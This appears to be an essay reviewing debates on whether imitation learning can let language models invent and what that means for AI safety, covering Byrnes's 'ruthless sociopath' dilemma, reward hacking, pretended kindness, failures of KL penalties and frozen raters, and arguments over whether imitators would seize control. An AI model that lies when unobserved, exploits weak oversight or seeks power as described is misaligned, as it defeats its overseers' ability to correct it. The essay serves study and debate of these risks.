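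The result makes sense because reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. It can also progress in stages. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, training can make the solution routine, and the model may then begin to solve a harder problem, previously out of reach, once in 1,000 attempts. After enough stages, the model may do things that the base model would practically never have done, even though no single stage added much. Most of the experiments in which reinforcement learning added little were short and used one fixed set of problems, so they couldn't have detected this.

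For long pieces of work, it also becomes harder to distinguish adding an ability from making an existing one reliable. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Someone who tested whole proofs would conclude that the model had gained a remarkable ability, even though tests of single steps would show no new ability.

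The published experiments used models far smaller than those that made the discoveries of 2026, and much less reinforcement learning. A more direct test would be to give a large base model, pretrained only on human writing, the same search system and proof checker that Turturean used, and count how many attempts it needs. If it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture with 100 times as much computing, imitation would deserve most of the credit for the ideas, and reinforcement learning would deserve credit for reducing the computing needed to find them. If it kept returning to Lovett and Zhang's false inequality, or stopped making progress where people had, that would be much better evidence for Byrnes's view than anything in the proofs.

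## What the answer means for AI safety

Byrnes brought up invention in an argument about the dangers of AI. Systems that imitate people tend to pick up human motives along with human skills. If imitation alone were enough for invention, developers might get new medicines and mathematics from systems that treat people about as well as other people do. If invention needs something else, the good behaviour of imitators is poor evidence of how systems that can invent will behave.

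*Foom & Doom 2* explains why a system that imitates people also picks up their motives. Suppose you see Ahmed wait in a queue and then get ice cream. If you have no social feelings, you learn only that queueing leads to ice cream, and you will queue only if you already want some. A system trained to predict Ahmed and act on its predictions will queue without first wanting ice cream. It will also wait its turn, if the people in its data usually do, even when pushing in would be quicker.

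### Byrnes's dilemma

Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that superintelligence will be ruthless by default, no matter how developers build it. He means that it would lie, cheat or steal whenever that served its goals, and wouldn't care whether anyone lived or died.

Byrnes sees two possibilities. If language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never get far beyond human data, and someone will eventually build superintelligence by another method. Or someone may find a way to take language models far beyond human data, which he thinks would mean changing them to search for actions that bring about their target outcomes. Either way, superintelligence would get its power from pursuing outcomes. Byrnes thinks a new method is more likely. He put the probability of AI doom at about 90% in Shapira's early 2026 interview with him, *How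 Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*.

He expects ruthlessness because a search for high scores will use any route that works. A system rewarded when people are happy might score highest by drugging them by force. A system that loses points when caught lying learns to avoid getting caught. Researchers who built reinforcement learning programs before language models became dominant saw milder versions of this all the time. One program paused a game of Tetris indefinitely so that it would never lose.

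The premise that imitation can't reach superintelligence rests on Byrnes's arguments about continual learning and selection, which nobody has tested directly. The discoveries of 2026 don't refute the premise, because the systems that made them also used reinforcement learning or search. But those discoveries suggest that developers have already gone some way towards making language models pursue outcomes.

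Byrnes would probably say that developers haven't gone far enough to test his prediction. He told Shapira that they were only "sprinkling" the pursuit of outcomes on top of imitation.

He has also described results that would confuse him. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable problems and got a system that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model's written reasoning stopped resembling any language and the model still behaved well. He might be confused if trained models started producing results that their base models would reach only once in $10^{100}$ attempts, even with clever sampling. Running a large base model with a proof checker and counting the attempts it needs would therefore provide evidence about safety as well as invention.

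Several commenters asked how Byrnes knew that imitation and the pursuit of outcomes were the only two options. He answered that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but that if there were another plausible route to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard about it. His guess is reasonable, but he gives little argument for it.

A bigger problem is that "pursuing outcomes" is a broad category. A chess program pursues an outcome, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless programs to play chess or design chips. A system that keeps whichever proofs pass a checker also selects by results, but it has no obvious reason to deceive anyone if the checker is sound and passing it is all that counts. The dilemma depends on the stronger claim that open-ended invention requires goals about the wider world. That claim is plausible for the systems Byrnes has in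 mind, which could found companies or run new sciences for centuries without help, but less so for a system that only does mathematics.

### Inventors who are not ruthless

Levoso replied that people already pursue outcomes without being ruthless. Human inventors want things, plan for them and learn from the results, and most also care about other people. An AI that imitated them faithfully might copy that care along with the planning.

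Byrnes agrees about people. He thinks evolution gave human brains social instincts that make kindness and other people's approval rewarding in themselves, and he researches how to give an AI system something similar. People are his best evidence that this is possible, but he doesn't regard them as proof, because kindness may develop only in someone who grows up with a human body, in a human community and at human speed.

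Levoso asked a slightly different question, whether imitation could copy the effects of those instincts without anyone understanding them. Byrnes accepts that today's models have largely done this, but he doubts that the effects would survive centuries of further learning. Levoso wasn't very optimistic either, and thought that developers who got language models to invent things in Byrnes's sealed box would probably make them ruthless by accident, unless they knew exactly what they were doing or were extremely lucky.

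Another commenter thought the right training pressure could produce real kindness. People who only pretend to care about their friends tend to get found out, so the easiest way to seem like a good friend is to be one. Developers can watch everything an AI system does and examine its internal activity, which should make pretending even harder.

Byrnes answered by imagining a person who wants only to have a great many grandchildren. This person can behave lovingly or honestly whenever they notice that it would help, and so should have at least as many grandchildren as an ordinary parent. Yet evolution produced ordinary parents. Byrnes says this is because evolution had no way to build such a specific desire into a brain, and because people aren't good enough at long-term planning to make the strategy work. If he's right about planning, pretending to be loving or honest becomes a better strategy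 as AI systems become more capable, and the human example becomes less reassuring.

Scribal training in Mesopotamia changed enormously over two thousand years, but every new pupil was born with much the same social instincts as the first clerks. Language models have no equivalent inheritance that training leaves untouched. A model's kindness is stored in the same weights as its knowledge, so training that adds knowledge can also change how kind it is.

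### Keeping a character while learning

One of Byrnes's commenters proposed giving models something like that fresh start by continuing character training for as long as they learn. In character training, developers describe the character they want and train the model to behave accordingly. Byrnes had worried that new material would eventually swamp the human text from pretraining, but developers could permanently keep character training at, say, 10% of all updates. The commenter thought it more than 50% likely that such a mixture would produce AI systems that were simply nice, but was less confident about superintelligence.

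Byrnes found the idea interesting but doubted that it would work. Character training relies on what the model learned from human text, where people who promise to be honest usually are. He imagined an internet on which everyone who wrote "I'm gonna be honest" immediately lied. If a model had learned from that text, character training it to be "honest" would make it lie. So the further a model's weights drift from pretraining, the less reason we have to expect the method to work.

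Developers could instead have a separate model, whose weights never change, rate the learner's behaviour. Byrnes thinks this fails too. If the ratings strongly affect training, he argues, the learner will find bad behaviour that the model rates highly. If they affect it only weakly, the learner will eventually drift too far for small corrections to bring it back.

Byrnes's argument about drift is weaker than it looks, because a model can change a great deal and still keep traits such as honesty and kindness. Ten years of studying physics doesn't usually make a student dishonest. The risk to these traits depends on whether the new training rewards acting against them. In one of his examples, a program first learns to play Pac-Man by imitating people who are nice to the ghosts. If it then trains for the highest score, it will soon stop being nice, because eating ghosts earns points. Training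 it to find its way around new mazes wouldn't reward eating ghosts.

Developers also use a penalty to keep a model close to the imitator it started as. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's behaviour, $\pi_0$ is the original imitator's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model always takes an action to which the imitator gives probability $q$, the penalty is $\beta\ln(1/q)$.

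*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is unreliable when $\pi_0$ only predicts a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible predictor is uncertain what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would almost never take. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and a harmful action would earn 10 points. If the person would take it once in $10^{12}$ such situations, a penalty based on that probability would be 27.6 points, enough to prevent it. If $\pi_0$ instead gives it a probability of one in 1,000, the penalty is only 6.9 points, and the model gains by taking it. Inventors work in unfamiliar situations, so this weakness matters most for the systems people would most like to use for invention.

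### Imitating a researcher you trust

Wyeth wants to use imitation to make AI safe. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, Wyeth argues that any AI system that reliably does what you want needs a detailed model of your values and must act on them. A faithful imitation of you would do both, because it would act on your values as you do.

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* develops this into a plan. If someone scanned your brain and ran a copy of it on a fast computer, the copy would probably still care about you and most of what you care about. Nobody can do that yet, so Wyeth suggests training a copy on a person's behaviour instead. If a copy of a safety researcher ran 100 times faster than the original, it would do a year's work in less than four days.

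Predicting a person is harder than being one, as Yudkowsky points out, so the network might have to become cleverer than the researcher, with unpredictable results. Wyeth would make prediction easier by giving the network recordings of the researcher's brain activity. At first the recordings would be recent enough to almost reveal the next action. They would then get gradually older, so the network would have to work out more and more of the thinking itself. The network should start from random weights, because a large pretrained model might already be much more capable than the researcher.

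Wyeth acknowledges several obstacles. The researcher would have to work in a carefully controlled setting, so that the network had to predict only the researcher and not the outside world. The copy could drift from the original over time. Imitation also produces much less capable systems than ordinary methods do, so the plan works best if other developers pause more dangerous projects. Wyeth also suspects that imitation with very large networks isn't safe by default.

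Byrnes's objection is a small version of his dilemma. If the copy can't learn as the researcher does, it will be no good at research that takes years. If developers add some other method of learning, the copy is no longer a pure imitator, and the argument for its safety no longer applies. Wyeth answers that an imitator could learn by imitation to update itself as people do. Such a system would avoid both problems, but nobody has built one.

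Byrnes also asked why the problem wouldn't already be solved if a faithful copy were possible, since developers could run a million copies at 100 times human speed and have them work on AI safety. Wyeth replied that copies might not stay faithful for a thousand years, and that people would eventually want a plan for going beyond human ability.

### Would an imitator take over?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitators of people would probably not cause human extinction. Nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An AI system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and imitators are trained to imitate people accurately.

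They then rebut six arguments for the opposite conclusion. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a person would". A learner that prefers simple explanations might therefore conclude that the people in its data were acting optimally. It would then act optimally itself, and the best way to achieve almost any goal might be to take control of everything first.

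Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones. Even very careful people don't seize control of the world to make sure a paper is well written. A learner would need an oddly complicated theory to model people as ordinary planners in most situations and perfect planners in a few.

Log loss favors realistic models of people where the data are plentiful. Suppose a clerk makes a mistake on one tablet in 100, and a model of a nearly perfect clerk gives mistakes a probability of one in a million. Its log loss is on average about 0.08 nats per tablet higher than that of a realistic model of the clerk. After 1,000 tablets, the record is typically more than $10^{35}$ times as probable under the realistic model. But the data contain no cases in which a clerk could have taken over the world, so log loss never directly tests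 either model's predictions for such cases.

Matthew Barnett probably made the strongest reply to the paper in 2024, in the comments on a forum post of the same name by Grilo (2024). He argued that nobody has ever controlled all of humanity because nobody has been able to, but that this doesn't show that nobody would want to. We have "zero data" on what people do with that much power, so we can't be confident about what a good imitation of them would do. People can certainly gain less complete control. Byrnes points out that Stalin ruled about 200 million people with only human intelligence.

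Grilo answered that most people lose interest in more wealth or power once they have plenty, and usually gain it gradually. An AI that imitated people would share these tendencies. Barnett replied that he would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want humanity to die out, so the danger also depends on whom developers train the AI to imitate.

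### An imitator good enough to invent

Barnett agreed with Cohen and Hutter that imitators are likely to be safe, but for a different reason. He thinks they won't become very powerful. That reason would not apply to an imitator that could invent as humanity has, especially if developers ran a million fast copies of it.

Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't require imitators to be weak, and it holds up fairly well for a perfect imitator. If replacing people with perfect imitators leaves the probability of every course of events unchanged, the imitators would invent and take over as often as people would. But if one person in 10,000 would seize total power given the chance, a million imitations of people picked at random would include about 100 that would. Wyeth's plan partly avoids this problem by imitating one trusted person.

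Invention also changes the situations that an imitator faces. A society of perfect imitators that started in Uruk would eventually have weapons and computers that no clerk there had imagined. The more an imitator invents, the sooner it gains powers that none of the people it learned from had. If no person has ever been in a comparable position, there may be no human behaviour for it to match.

A trained network's ability to invent and its safety both depend on whether it acts as people would in situations its data don't cover. Wyeth expects an imitator to succeed at both or fail at both, because its ability to pursue goals comes from copying people who have decent ones. Developers could then find and correct failures before the system became dangerous. That may be right, but failures of ability are much easier to notice than bad motives, because a proof checker can reject a bad proof and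 no comparable test exists for motives.

Cohen and Hutter don't extend their conclusion to systems that plan far ahead and are trained to be as competent as possible. They consider those systems a serious extinction risk and want governments to restrict them. The case for pure imitators doesn't cover the systems that made the AI discoveries of 2026, because reinforcement learning helped to produce those discoveries.

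*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* proposes a more cautious imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure what the person would do. This should make it safer in unfamiliar situations. But an AI imitating a clerk that had never seen a sign used for its sound would probably ask for help just before it wrote "life" with an arrow, so the person would have to think of the pun.
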